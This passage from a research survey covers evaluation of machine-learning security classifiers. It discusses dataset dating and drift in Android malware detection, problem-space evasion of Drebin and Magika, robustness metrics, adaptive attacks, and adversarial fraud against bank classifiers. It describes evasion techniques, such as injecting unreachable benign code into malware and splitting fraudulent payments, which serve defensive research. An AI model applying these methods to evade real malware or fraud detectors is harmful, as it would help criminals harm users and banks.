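| Drebin | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| MalScan | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| RAMDA | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| HCC | 0.91 | 0.72 |

Every classifier scored 0.16 to 0.20 higher on APIGraph than on Transcendent. In Transcendent, new malware families steadily replaced those from 2014, while APIGraph showed no clear trend.

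The way researchers built the datasets may explain this. APIGraph's harmless apps come almost entirely from Google Play, and 82% of its malware is from VirusShare, a repository of malicious files, so a classifier can use an app's origin as a shortcut. An app also needs flags from at least 15 antivirus engines to count as malicious in APIGraph, but only four in Transcendent. A high threshold tends to leave out malware that is harder to recognise. When Chow and colleagues rebuilt APIGraph with a threshold of two, HCC's AUT fell from 0.84 to 0.77 over the whole test period and to 0.68 over the last 18 months. Changing the threshold made no clear difference on Transcendent. Chow and colleagues do not calculate how much each cause contributes to the gap between the datasets.

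Test results also depend on which years are used for training and testing. MalScan, which classifies apps by the structure of their function calls, had an AUT of 0.42 on the Transcendent dataset when trained on 2015 and tested on 2016. Trained on 2017 and tested on 2018, it reached 0.83 and beat Drebin and HCC, both of which beat it in the other three pairs of years. A researcher who used only the last pair could have reported MalScan as the best of the three. Chow and colleagues call this "temporal luck" and propose reporting the mean and standard deviation of the AUT over several starting years. Drebin has a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.06, while MalScan has a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.16.

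Months with little data can also distort the average, because AUT gives every month the same weight. Transcendent has only 75 apps from December 2016. Leaving out that month raised HCC's AUT from 0.46 to 0.49 in a test over the full period.

### When did a file appear?

A time-ordered test is reliable only if its dates are accurate. An Android app may carry the date its code was last modified, but an attacker can easily change this date, and Google's developer tools have removed it by default since 2016. Other recorded dates are when the app was uploaded to a market, when AndroZoo downloaded it, and when someone first submitted it to VirusTotal for scanning.

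Transcendent uses the date in the code. To check what difference this makes, Chow and colleagues drew new samples from AndroZoo by the same rules, three from the collection as it stood in 2019 and three from the 2025 collection. In the 2025 samples, on average, more of the malware dated 2017 and 2018 belonged to families already in the 2014 training data. Old malware had reappeared on the markets in the meantime and still carried its original date. The measured drift therefore depends partly on when a researcher collects the files.

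Dates from AndroZoo and VirusTotal are poor substitutes for a market's own dates. Chow and colleagues compared them for 430,000 apps that appeared on Google Play between 2021 and 2023. On a scale where 1 means the dates match, VirusTotal's dates scored between 0.13 and 0.23 against Google's, and AndroZoo's scored between 0.24 and 0.76. Even after the researchers aligned the dates to allow for the normal delay between an app's release and its collection, VirusTotal's dates for malware in 2023 were no closer to Google's than random dates.

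They then built a new dataset, HYPERCUBE, from 196,450 Google Play apps published between 2021 and 2023, using upload dates, 10% malware and a threshold of two antivirus detections for labelling an app as malware. The average AUT on datasets drawn this way ranged from 0.27 for RAMDA to 0.46 for HCC, with 0.43 for Drebin. When they kept the same amount of malware but reduced the number of harmless apps until malware made up 42%, Drebin's AUT rose to 0.59. They acknowledge that a low score does not prove that a dataset is realistic. The low threshold may also let in more wrong labels.

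Other recent datasets cover longer periods. *LAMDA* has over a million Android apps spanning 12 years, but Chow and colleagues criticise its use of AndroZoo's download dates and its threshold of four detections. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) also treats reliable dates as a requirement for drift research and discusses KronoDroid, another dated Android collection.

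There is less evidence for Windows malware detectors. *EXE-Bench* (2026) notes that most evaluations of these detectors ignore the order in which files appeared, even when the data cover several years. According to *LFreeDA* (2025), many existing datasets are outdated or lack the original programs, and harmless Windows files usually have no dates. *LFreeDA* uses malware up to December 2024, but has to assume that harmless software stays about the same.

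The measured decay on Windows looks smaller than on Android. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on Windows files from September 2019 and earlier, using features that can be read without running the files. Its F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91 in about a year. But about 55% of the files in the dataset were malicious, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.71. With the same detection and false alarm rates but a realistic share of malware, the F1 would probably be lower, and its drop over the year might be larger.

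### How common are flawed tests?

Arp and colleagues looked for ten kinds of mistake in 30 papers published over ten years at four leading security conferences. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped to settle disagreements. Every paper had at least three of the mistakes, wholly or in part. The most common were unrepresentative data, in 90% of the papers, and data snooping, in 73%. More than half the papers used unsuitable performance measures, tested classifiers only in the laboratory or did not properly consider attacks on the classifier itself.

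Shortcut features were clearly present in 20% of the papers. The true figure may be higher, because many papers did not examine why their model made its decisions, and the reviewers could not tell whether those models relied on shortcuts. Arp and colleagues chose the 30 papers to cover a variety of topics, so the percentages are not estimates for the whole field. They contacted 135 authors, and all 49 who replied accepted that their paper might have at least one of the problems.

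Testing practice has only partly improved. In *Impact of "TESSERACT"*, McFadden, Kan and colleagues counted 415 citations of the original study by September 2024. Among the citing papers, they list 27 that corrected both the time order and the class ratio, 34 that corrected only the time order, and 17 that corrected only the class ratio. Ten used AUT. Chow and colleagues separately checked 42 Android malware datasets against their own five recommendations. They found that 40 broke at least three, and that researchers had tested only seven on more than one division of the years.

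### Ordinary change and change that attackers cause

Much of the change in software is unrelated to classifiers. When Google releases a new version of Android, developers start using its functions, and both harmless apps and malware begin to look different. Malware authors also change their programs when they find new ways to make money. Other changes are responses to detection. Saul and colleagues cite research showing that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public scanners such as VirusTotal and revise the code until no scanner flags it.

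The TESSERACT experiments did not test classifiers against attackers who could query them. TESSERACT trained its models on 2014 data and tested them on existing apps, whose developers could not have tried them against those models. The developers may have tried their apps against commercial antivirus engines, and changes that fool one detector often fool others. The measured decay therefore probably includes some deliberate evasion, but a deployed classifier that attackers can query might decay faster.

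Ordinary change is best studied in harmless files, since their developers usually have no reason to evade a malware detector. If a fixed classifier raises false alarms on a growing share of them, harmless software has probably changed. Chow and colleagues found that false alarm rates stayed fairly steady on the APIGraph dataset but varied much more on Transcendent, though the mix of markets may have contributed to the variation. Kan and colleagues saw little decline in the F1 for harmless apps, but this is weak evidence of stability, because a classifier that flags nothing would still score 0.95 on that class when 90% of apps are harmless. Researchers often cannot compare harmless files over time on Windows, because those files usually lack dates.

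Changes in malware are harder to interpret. A new family might be an attempt to escape detection or just the work of a new criminal group. Saul and colleagues used a large language model to write detection rules based on what malware does when it runs, such as which files it creates or deletes. These rules held up over time much better than features of the file itself. Evasion would produce this pattern, because malware authors can disguise a file by encrypting or compressing its code without changing what the program does. But a new compiler can also change how a program looks without changing its behaviour, so the result is only indirect evidence of evasion.

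In *LAMDA*, four detectors did much worse as the time since training grew, but their F1 was higher in 2019–2022 than in 2018. This is some evidence that drift is not a steady race between attackers and detectors. A classifier can recover like this without retraining if older kinds of malware become common again. Chow and colleagues heard from companies that malware still circulates years after it first appeared, which also suggests that some criminals do not bother to adapt.

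Labeling errors can hide some of the most successful evasion. Both TESSERACT studies counted an app as harmless if no antivirus engine flagged it, so a classifier that let through malware every engine had missed would be scored as correct. Waiting before labeling apps helps because engines often detect malware later, and Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that the engines' verdicts settle after about a year. Missing malware that stays undetected for longer still doesn't count as an error.

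None of these studies estimates how much of the drift comes from attackers responding to detection. To estimate it, researchers could have a company deploy one detector and keep a similar one secret, then compare how both perform on malware from before and after the deployment. If malware began to evade the deployed detector but not the secret one, that would be evidence that attackers were responding to the deployed one. The comparison would miss evasion that works against both.

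## How do attackers evade a classifier, and how is resistance measured?

Evasion is hard to distinguish from ordinary change in field data, so researchers mostly study it by altering malicious inputs themselves. Many experiments alter only the numbers that the classifier receives, but a criminal has to send a real file or make a real payment. These experiments may therefore include attacks that are impossible in practice, or make a classifier look robust when a real file could easily evade it.

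### Feature vectors and working programs

Suppose an app's feature vector contains a 1 for "asks permission to read text messages". A researcher can change the 1 to a 0 directly in the vector, but a malware author who removes the permission from the app can no longer steal text messages. Researchers call the set of possible vectors the "feature space" and the set of real objects, such as programs and payments, the "problem space".

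For images, the difference between changing the input and changing its features hardly matters, because an attacker can set each pixel directly. For software, a separate step computes the features from the program, and an attacker usually cannot reverse this step. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. Different programs can have the same feature vector, and some vectors do not correspond to any program. The step also has no gradient, so the attacker cannot use the slope of the classifier's score to work out how to change the code. He has to change the program and then check how its features changed.

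Changing a program to alter one feature often alters others too. In the earlier example, a linear scorer gave a malicious file 2.8, and adding three features worth −1.0 each brought the score below zero. But in a real app, each of these features needs supporting code. If this code adds three more features, worth +0.3, +0.2 and −0.1, each addition lowers the score by only 0.6, so the attacker needs five additions, which change 20 features in total. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unplanned changes "side-effect features". These can also help the attacker, but he usually can't calculate their effect in advance.

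An attack in feature space is necessary for a real attack but not sufficient. If no permitted change to a program's feature vector fools the classifier, no change to the program will either, provided the permitted changes include every effect that altering the program could have on the vector. A change to the vector that fools the classifier can be turned into a real attack if the attacker knows how to set each feature independently to any value. Attackers can do this with pixels, but rarely with software.

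### Four conditions for a realistic attack

Pierazzi and colleagues argue that anyone who designs an attack on real objects should specify four things:

- Available changes: what the attacker can do to the object. He may be able to add code to a program but not remove any.
- Preserved behaviour: what the object must still do afterwards. Malware must still steal the passwords, and a fraudulent payment must still bring in money. No general method can prove that two programs behave identically, so researchers check this with tests.
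- Plausibility: whether a person who inspects the object would take it for a normal one.
- Survival of preprocessing: whether the changes remain after automatic steps such as compressing an image or deleting unused code.

Earlier attacks on malware detectors often failed to meet at least one of these conditions. One attack added permissions that no code in the app used, so a simple check could find and remove them. Another broke most of the apps it altered, typically after ten or more changes.

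### Real apps that evade Drebin and Sec-SVM

Pierazzi and colleagues then designed an attack to meet all four conditions. They copied working parts of harmless Android apps into malicious ones, in places where the copied code would never run. They only added code, and they limited new permissions because too many would look suspicious.

The researchers used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly 10% of them malicious. The attacker had full knowledge of both targets, Drebin's ordinary linear SVM and Sec-SVM, the version with capped weights. The researchers split the apps at random instead of by date so that drift could not be mistaken for evasion.

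Every app that their software altered without an error evaded the classifier. The software failed on some apps, however, and Pierazzi and colleagues left these out of the success rate because they attributed the failures to bugs in a research tool. They also left out malware that the classifier had already missed. The table shows how the result changes if failed alterations count as failed attacks, for the version of the attack that stops as soon as the score falls below zero:

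| | Linear SVM | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious apps in the test set | 5,952 | 5,952 |
| Detected before the attack | 5,330 | 4,108 |
| Evasion among apps altered without error | 100% | 100% |
| Evasion among all apps detected before the attack | 89.5% | 80.4% |
| Share of all 5,952 apps let through after the attack | 90.6% | 86.5% |

Sec-SVM did little better than the ordinary SVM on any of these counts, and it missed far more unaltered malware. Demontis and colleagues had estimated that an attacker would have to change about ten times as many features to evade it. Pierazzi and colleagues also had to change more features, but one piece of copied code changes many features at once, so the work increased much less than the number of changed features. On measures of the whole program, apps altered to evade Sec-SVM differed little from those altered to evade the ordinary SVM. Altering an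 app usually took less than 100 seconds, and never more than about 33 minutes.

Pierazzi and colleagues tested whether the altered apps kept their behaviour only by installing and starting them on a simulated phone. This shows that the apps ran, but not that every malicious function still worked. The result also applies only to classifiers that inspect an app without running it. The copied code never runs, so a detector that monitors the app's behaviour should record much the same activity as before.

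### Attacks through a surrogate and attacks through queries

An attacker without full knowledge of the target can develop the attack on a surrogate model, or query the target and learn from its outputs.

| | Surrogate attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | What kind of features or inputs the target uses | What kinds of change might affect the answer |
| Resources needed | Data similar to the target's training data, and computing power | Repeated access to the target's answers |
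| Contact with the target | Possibly none before the real attempt | Often many attempts |
| Main difficulty | The surrogate may differ from the target | The defender may notice or limit the attempts |

An attacker with "zero knowledge" usually still knows something. In Pierazzi and colleagues' scheme, the attacker knows roughly how the classifier examines an input, for instance that it reads a program's code without running it.

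The success of a surrogate attack depends on what the defender keeps secret. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio et al., 2025) measured this on Magika, Google's network for identifying file types. Gmail uses Magika to help choose a specialised malware scanner for each attachment, so an attacker who disguises the file type can get a malicious file sent to the wrong scanner. Attackers could realistically have full knowledge of the model, because Google had published the same one it used in Gmail.

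Nasr and colleagues then tested what would happen if Google kept its model's weights secret. They collected 20 million files similar to Magika's training data and trained surrogate models with the same design but different random starting points. Ten-byte alterations prepared on one surrogate fooled the target 35% of the time, compared with at least 90% for an attacker with full knowledge. Alterations prepared to fool several surrogates at once succeeded almost as often as those prepared on the target itself. Giving the target a different network design made these attacks harder but did not prevent them.

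Query attacks need no such collection of files, but each query carries a risk for the attacker. A fraudster who tests a stolen card may lose the card, and a mail provider can block an account that sends hundreds of suspicious attachments. A success rate after 10,000 queries is therefore little evidence of how an attack would perform against a service that blocks users after 20. Attackers can also combine the methods by using a surrogate to choose which queries to send, as in *REPLICANT*.

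### Size of change and rate of success

The smallest successful change is the size of the smallest alteration that makes a classifier misclassify an input. For an input x with true class y and an alteration δ, it is

d(x) = min size(δ) such that f(x + δ) ≠ y

If an attack succeeds by changing five bytes, d(x) is at most five, but a better attack might need only three. Such measurements therefore tend to overstate a classifier's robustness.

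The attack success rate at budget k is the share of attempted evasions that succeed with a change no larger than k. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) uses this definition and measures the change by counting the yes/no features that differ between the original and altered malware. If the attacker queries the classifier, the budget should limit the number of queries too.

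A security evaluation curve shows how performance changes as the budget grows, starting with the ordinary test result at a budget of zero. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) treats a slower decline as a sign of a more secure classifier. In one example in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017), several classifiers performed equally well without an attack but declined at very different rates under attack. Logistic regression with 20,000 features was clearly the best at every budget, which an ordinary test could not have shown.

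An attacker with full knowledge of Magika, a neural network that identifies file types, could make it misidentify more than half of 1,130 test files by changing fewer than three bytes per file, and 90% by changing five. The files covered 113 types, and the attack was allowed to damage them. Nasr and colleagues then tested seven common formats and required the altered files to still work. Reaching 90% took up to 13 bytes, depending on the format, so this requirement made evasion harder but did not prevent it.

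Magika reads at most 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. Changing thirteen bytes therefore alters 0.8% of what it reads, even in a file of several megabytes. That proportion is similar to the changes in other attacks on neural networks.

Nasr and colleagues also question whether the number of changed bytes measures an attacker's effort. Researchers limit how much an attack can change an image because a person must still see the same object. Malware has no such limit, since a file with 1,000 changed bytes is still malware if it does the same damage. Changing 100 bytes in a comment that nobody sees is no more suspicious than changing 10. They still find the count useful for comparing defences, and a model that can be evaded by changing very few bytes is fragile.

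A success rate per file can also understate the danger from a persistent attacker. After Nasr and colleagues helped develop a defence for Gmail's version of Magika, an attacker with large resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Ten independent attempts at that rate would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of producing at least one success. Real attempts are probably not independent, since a defence that stops one altered file may stop similar ones. A report should therefore state whether its rate is per attempt, per file or per attacker.

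### When two curves cross

Suppose a company tests two detectors on the same ten malicious files and finds the smallest number of changes with which each file evades each detector:

- Detector A: 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6
- Detector B: 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 8, 9, 10, 12, 14

The attack success rate at a given budget is the share of files that need no more changes than the budget allows:

| Changes allowed | Success against A | Success against B |
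|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 30% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 20% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 50% |
| 6 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 80% |
| 14 | 100% | 100% |

Detector A is better against an attacker who can make up to three changes, and detector B is better against one who can make between five and thirteen. A researcher could make either detector look better by reporting results for only one number of changes.

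Averages don't solve this problem, because they can hide weaknesses and depend on the range of budgets chosen. The smallest successful change averages 4.5 for A and 6.0 for B, so B looks more resistant, even though half the files evade it after one or two changes. The attack success rate averaged over budgets from 0 to 6 is 36% for A and 40% for B, which favours A, but extending the range to 14 gives 70% for A and 60% for B, which favours B. AUT, the average of a score over time, similarly hides bad months.

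Curves also cross in real experiments. In the Drebin experiments, the weakly regularised neural network missed less unaltered malware than the strongly regularised one, but missed more once the attacker could add five features. A company that doesn't know how many changes attackers can easily make should at least look at the whole curve.

### Certified bounds

An attack can prove that a classifier is vulnerable but not that it is robust. A certified bound is a mathematical proof that no alteration within a stated limit changes the classifier's answer for a given input.

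Resistance to a limited number of changes is easy to prove for a linear classifier. If a malicious file scores 2.8 and changing a yes/no feature can move the score by at most 0.2, then 13 changes lower it by at most 2.6. The score stays above the threshold of zero, so no attack that changes 13 or fewer features can succeed. Such proofs are much harder for neural networks, and the certified limit is often well below the smallest change that would fool the network.

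Attacks and certificates together give a range for the adversarial error. Suppose an attack within the limit succeeds on 30 of 100 malicious files, and a certificate proves that no attack within the limit can succeed on another 45. The remaining 25 are undecided, so the adversarial error on the 100 files is between 30% and 55%.

A certificate covers only the changes its designers considered. In the side-effect features example, each addition to the app changed four features, so a guarantee against 13 changed features would cover at most three additions. One large piece of copied code could exceed the limit by itself. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) criticizes both experimental and theoretical guarantees more broadly. Most researchers call a network robust if it correctly classifies a certain share of altered test inputs, but it is unclear what this means for many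 deployed systems.

### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

An attack may fail because the classifier is robust or because the attack is poorly suited to that classifier. Some defences make gradients useless to an attacker without removing the misclassified points near an input, which researchers call "gradient masking". An attack that follows gradients will then fail, but another attack may still find those points.

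An adaptive attack is one that researchers design for a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works, after the defence is final. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes tests without such attacks as "of very limited utility". Engineers who adjust a defence until a fixed set of attacks fails may overfit it to those attacks, much as a model overfits its training data. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) compares running a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data, and adds that any later change to the defence calls for a new adaptive attack.

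One defence that failed such a test was k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps the largest outputs in each layer of a neural network and sets the others to zero. A slight change in the input can alter which outputs are kept, so the network's answer changes abruptly and its gradient gives an attacker little guidance. The defence's designers intended this to stop attacks that follow gradients, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, reduced the defended network's accuracy under attack substantially below what the designers had claimed. One option they recommend when gradients are misleading is an attack that uses only the model's scores or answers.

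Tramèr and colleagues did the same to twelve other defences published at leading machine-learning conferences. The designers of almost all thirteen had already tried adaptive attacks, but researchers often reuse an attack that worked against an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original tests, though no single attack would have worked against every defence. The result shows that the quality of an adaptive test depends on the effort the testers put into it. It does not show that every published defence would fail, because Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas.

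Testing a detector with several attacks can also reveal more weaknesses than testing it with any one of them. Suppose that, out of ten files, one attack evades the detector with files 1 to 4 and another with files 3 to 7. Their success rates are 40% and 50%, but an attacker who can use both has a success rate of 70%. *Obfuscated Gradients* therefore recommends reporting the result of the best attack on each input, instead of the average result of the best single attack.

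Good recent tests follow these principles. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* tuned each attack to the defence under test and allowed its gradient attacks 10,000 steps. It also reported errors on unaltered files, so that a defence could not score well by flagging everything. Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the training algorithm for the defended Magika and lacked only its random choices and a few secrets. A defender can replace a leaked secret much more easily than a whole design.

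Nasr and colleagues aimed to make Magika hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of Gmail's malware detection. They do not claim that their defence makes it immune to evasion. Their goal is more realistic for a company than immunity, but testers must then compare how hard it is to fool the classifier with how hard it is to get past the rest of the system.

### Evasion outside the laboratory

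There is little public evidence of how criminals evade deployed classifiers. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) concludes from real-world evidence, including three case studies, that attackers mostly use simple tactics. Apruzzese and colleagues published screenshots of 100 evasive phishing pages, apparently the same 100 that NIST's taxonomy describes. They also examined entries to a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors, but contestants have different incentives from criminals.

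More recently, Nasr and colleagues also wrote that there are very few known cases of criminals using gradients to cause harm through a deployed system. The usual explanation is that other methods are easier. For intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the finding that there is no concrete evidence of such an attack. It argues that real attackers cannot see the model and that simple changes made without any knowledge of it are more practical. However, attackers can sometimes see the model, because companies sometimes publish the ones they use, as in the Magika case.

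*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides larger-scale evidence about malware that was hard to detect when it first appeared. Its dataset contains 3.2 million files first submitted to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024, including a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products flagged at first. Five or more products with no known links to each other flagged each of these files in a later scan, at least 30 days after submission.

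Joyce and colleagues trained a classifier made of many decision trees on the first year of ordinary files. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it detected 94.48% of the ordinary malware from the following 12 weeks. They then tested it on harder groups of malware, using the same 303,000 harmless files each time:

| Malware in the test | Malicious files | Share of all files in the test | Area under the precision-recall curve |
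|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 303,000 | 50% | 0.997 |
| Families absent from the training set | 2,709 | 0.9% | 0.899 |
| Challenge set | 6,315 | 2.0% | 0.572 |

The score fell to 0.572 partly because malware was rarer in that test, which lowers precision. But malware was even rarer in the test on new families, where the classifier scored 0.899, so the files in the challenge set must also be harder to recognise. A measure that does not depend on the share of malware supports this. The chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one was 99.7% for the ordinary test set and 95.4% for the challenge set.

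The antivirus products and the classifier therefore had trouble with some of the same files, but this does not show that the malware authors were trying to evade detection. As in the TESSERACT studies, malware that no product ever flags counts as harmless, so it is missing from the challenge set.

Security practitioners have looked for signs that phishers evade classifiers deliberately. RSA's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* (2023), a conference talk on real phishing pages, announced eleven evasion tactics and a measurement of how often phishers automate their attacks. None of these sources estimates what share of all phishing pages, malicious files or fraudulent payments gets past a classifier because somebody designed it to. Companies could estimate this only for attempts they later discover, and they may not want to publish the result.

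## What is different about fraud detection?

Most of the experiments so far used images or software. A fraudster has more freedom than a malware author, because he can choose the amount and time of a payment and doesn't have to keep a program working. But the classifier also uses the history of the card and the shop, which he usually doesn't know, and he can lose the card if an attempt fails. The bank also faces difficulties, because fraud is rare, investigators can check only a few payments a day, and the bank often takes weeks to learn about fraud they didn't catch.

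### How a bank checks a payment

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe five layers of control, based on the system of the company they worked with:

1. The terminal checks the PIN, the balance and whether the card is active.
2. Blocking rules, which investigators write by hand, refuse payments that are clearly suspicious. A payment that passes is authorised.
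3. Scoring rules, also written by hand, give each authorised payment a score. A high score might go to a payment made less than an hour after one on another continent.
4. A classifier estimates the probability that the payment is fraudulent.
5. Investigators phone the holders of the most suspicious cards, and block a card if they find fraud.

The classifier in this system scores a payment only after authorisation, so a fraudster cannot tell from an approval at the till how the classifier scored it. He may find out later, when the card stops working.

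One of the datasets used by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues has 54 million online payments from ten months, or about 180,000 a day. About 0.2% were fraudulent, which is some 360 a day. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day, so they flagged the 100 riskiest cards instead of setting a fixed threshold. Under this rule, a fraudulent payment doesn't have to look genuine. It only has to look less suspicious than those on 100 other cards, which is easier on a day with a lot of fraud. (Real systems raise alerts as payments come in, so the daily ranking is a simplification.)

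The natural measure of success is then precision, counted in cards instead of payments. If investigators check 100 cards and find that 40 are fraudulent, the card precision is 0.4. If only 50 cards were fraudulent that day, the highest possible card precision was 0.5, and the classifier achieved 80% of it. False alarms use up investigators' time, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that investigators may start to ignore alerts if too many are false. Blocking a genuine customer's payment is also harmful, so the blocking rules have to be very precise.

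### One payment changes the score of the next

Features that summarise past payments, such as the card's average spending or the place of the last purchase, change with each new payment. The small scorer from the beginning has one such feature, the number of earlier payments in the past hour. Suppose a fraudster wants to spend €900 abroad, and the bank flags scores above 2:

| Plan | Payment | Amount | Abroad | Earlier payments | Score |
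|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One payment | €900 | 1.8 | 1 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Three payments within an hour | First €300 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1.6 |
| | Second €300 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| | Third €300 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

A researcher who changed only the amount in the feature vector, from €900 to €300, would record a successful evasion. In practice, only the first of the three payments stays below the threshold. Once the second triggers an alert, the investigators check all recent payments on the card and find the first one too. Copied code in a malicious app has similar side effects, but they occur in the same input, whereas in fraud detection they affect later inputs.

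Summaries can also help the fraudster. Suppose another scorer compares each amount with the average of the card's last five payments, all of them €40. A payment of €200 is five times the average. If a payment of €120 goes through first, the average rises to €56, and €200 is only 3.6 times as much. To plan this reliably, the fraudster would have to know the card's history and how the bank calculates its features.

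### Labels from investigators and from complaints

A bank gets its labels in three ways. Investigators label the payments on the cards they check, usually within days. Cardholders report other frauds when they read their statements, which may be weeks later. If nobody disputes a payment for long enough, the bank assumes it was genuine and adds it to the training data with that label.

The classifier's alerts thus determine which recent payments get a label. Suppose that 90 familiar frauds and 20 of a new kind occur on one day, and the classifier gives the new ones low scores. The investigators find 60 of the familiar frauds and none of the new ones. The next day's model can learn from 60 recent examples of the familiar fraud but none of the new kind. A month later, cardholders have reported half of the new frauds, so the training data contain ten of them labelled as fraud and ten very similar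 ones labelled as genuine.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested how best to use such labels on more than 75 million online payments made by European card holders in 2013 and 2014–2015. They removed the card number from the features because the classifier could otherwise have learned which cards were compromised and been credited with detecting later frauds on them. A real bank would have prevented those frauds by blocking the cards.

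In the main experiment, the labels of unchecked payments arrived after a week. Every day they trained random forests on 15 days of investigators' labels and 8 days of delayed labels. They compared four ways to use them:

- one forest trained on all the labels together
- one trained only on the investigators' labels
- one trained only on the delayed labels
- the average of the last two forests' probabilities

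In both datasets, averaging the two forests gave more precise alerts than training one forest on the pooled labels. In the pooled set, the delayed labels far outnumber the investigators' labels, which therefore have little influence. The forest trained only on investigators' labels also produced more precise alerts than the pooled one. But it was by far the worst at ranking all payments by risk, presumably because its training data included few ordinary payments. A new fraud that resembles ordinary spending is likely to be among the payments it ranks badly.

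They also tested a forest that, unrealistically, received correct labels for every payment of the past week. It beat the forest trained on delayed labels by every measure, which suggests that payments change enough within a week or two to make older labels less useful. To create a sharper change, they joined payments from two separate months, and they repeated this ten times. After the change, card precision fell by 12.5% for the forest trained on delayed labels and by 7.7% for the average of the two forests.

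### Why reweighting did not remove the bias

Statisticians have a standard correction for training examples that are not a random sample. They give each example the weight

w = P(checked) / P(checked, given its features and label)

so that examples which were unlikely to get into the sample count for more. A payment with a 50% chance of being checked gets a fiftieth of the weight of one with a 1% chance.

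The correction made the alerts less precise. Investigators check the payments that look most like fraud, so the correction gives the least weight to the examples most useful for learning to detect fraud. To confirm that the correction itself worked, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues replaced the investigators' choices with random payments above €500. This sample was also unrepresentative, but selection depended only on the amount, and the correction improved the classifier.

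Investigators could reduce the bias by also checking some payments that do not look suspicious. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because every such check takes time away from checking a riskier one. Checking more cards a day improved detection in their experiments, and they suggest that companies compare the gain with the cost of hiring more staff.

### Which attacks carry over to fraud

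Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, examined whether standard evasion attacks would work against a bank. Their analysis contains no experiments, but it identifies what each kind of attack would lack:

| Attack | What it requires | Obstacle in card fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack with full knowledge | The model and all the features of the payment | The fraudster can't see or set many features, such as the recent fraud rate at a terminal |
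| Query attack | Many answers from the classifier | Each query uses a stolen card, and an approval may be followed by a block |
| Surrogate attack | Labelled payments, or many queries | Labelled data are hard to get, and the classifier changes as the bank updates it |
| Mimicry, which imitates genuine payments | Examples of genuine payments | The payment must also fit the history of the particular card |

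Gradient attacks that change as few features as possible are somewhat better suited to fraud, because they can work when the attacker controls only some of the inputs. The attacker still has to find a real payment that produces the desired summaries when the bank combines it with the card's history. Lunghi and colleagues write that such payments are generally very hard to find and may not exist. They consider poisoning less practical than evasion, because a fraudster could hardly add enough payments to influence the training data.

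Most of these obstacles would shrink if the fraudster had more cards. With an unlimited supply, he could use each card once and wouldn't have to wait to see whether it survived. He could also finish before the bank updated its classifier. The number of cards is therefore a better measure of his budget than the size of his changes. Lunghi and colleagues leave open how many cards a serious attack would need. They also warn that a bank that overestimates the danger may give up accuracy every day for little benefit.

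Earlier experiments avoided some of the obstacles by giving the attacker more information. Attacks on BankSealer, a fraud detection system for online banking, assumed that malware on the victim's device let the fraudster read past transactions, according to a later paper from the same group. Installing such malware is much harder than stealing a card, and it still would not reveal the terminal's history, which BankSealer ignores but other systems use.

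### A simulated fraudster who learns from each attempt

That later paper, *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025), tests an attacker with less knowledge. He uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward, in this case a fraud that the classifier accepts. He has no training data and never sees the model. He controls some features, knows others that he can't change, and doesn't know the rest. Every query is a real attempt at fraud, so the success rate includes the failures he learns from.

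One set of tests used artificial payments from a public generator. The targets were a random forest and a neural network, each combined with a rule that rejected any payment with a feature among the 10% most extreme values. The table gives the percentage of frauds accepted over 4,000 attempts. For comparison, it also shows the best result of a simple mimicry attack that had access to genuine payments:

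| Features the attacker can't see or change | Forest: learning | Forest: mimicry | Network: learning | Network: mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| Summaries of the terminal's history | 53 | 57 | 91 | 60 |
| Summaries of the customer's history | 74 | 66 | 92 | 75 |
| Both | 28 | 26 | 97 | 33 |

The last row is closest to the situation of someone with a stolen card. The two classifiers missed 18% and 19% of ordinary frauds, but under attack the network missed 97% and the forest 28%. The network became easier to evade when the attacker controlled fewer features, perhaps because there were fewer values to search.

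In this simulation, the fraudster also loses the card when a payment is rejected. Over 4,000 attempts, he would lose about 120 cards against the network and about 2,880 against the forest. Over the first 300 attempts, he would lose about 60 cards against the network, where his success rate was 80%, and about 228 against the forest, where it was 24%.

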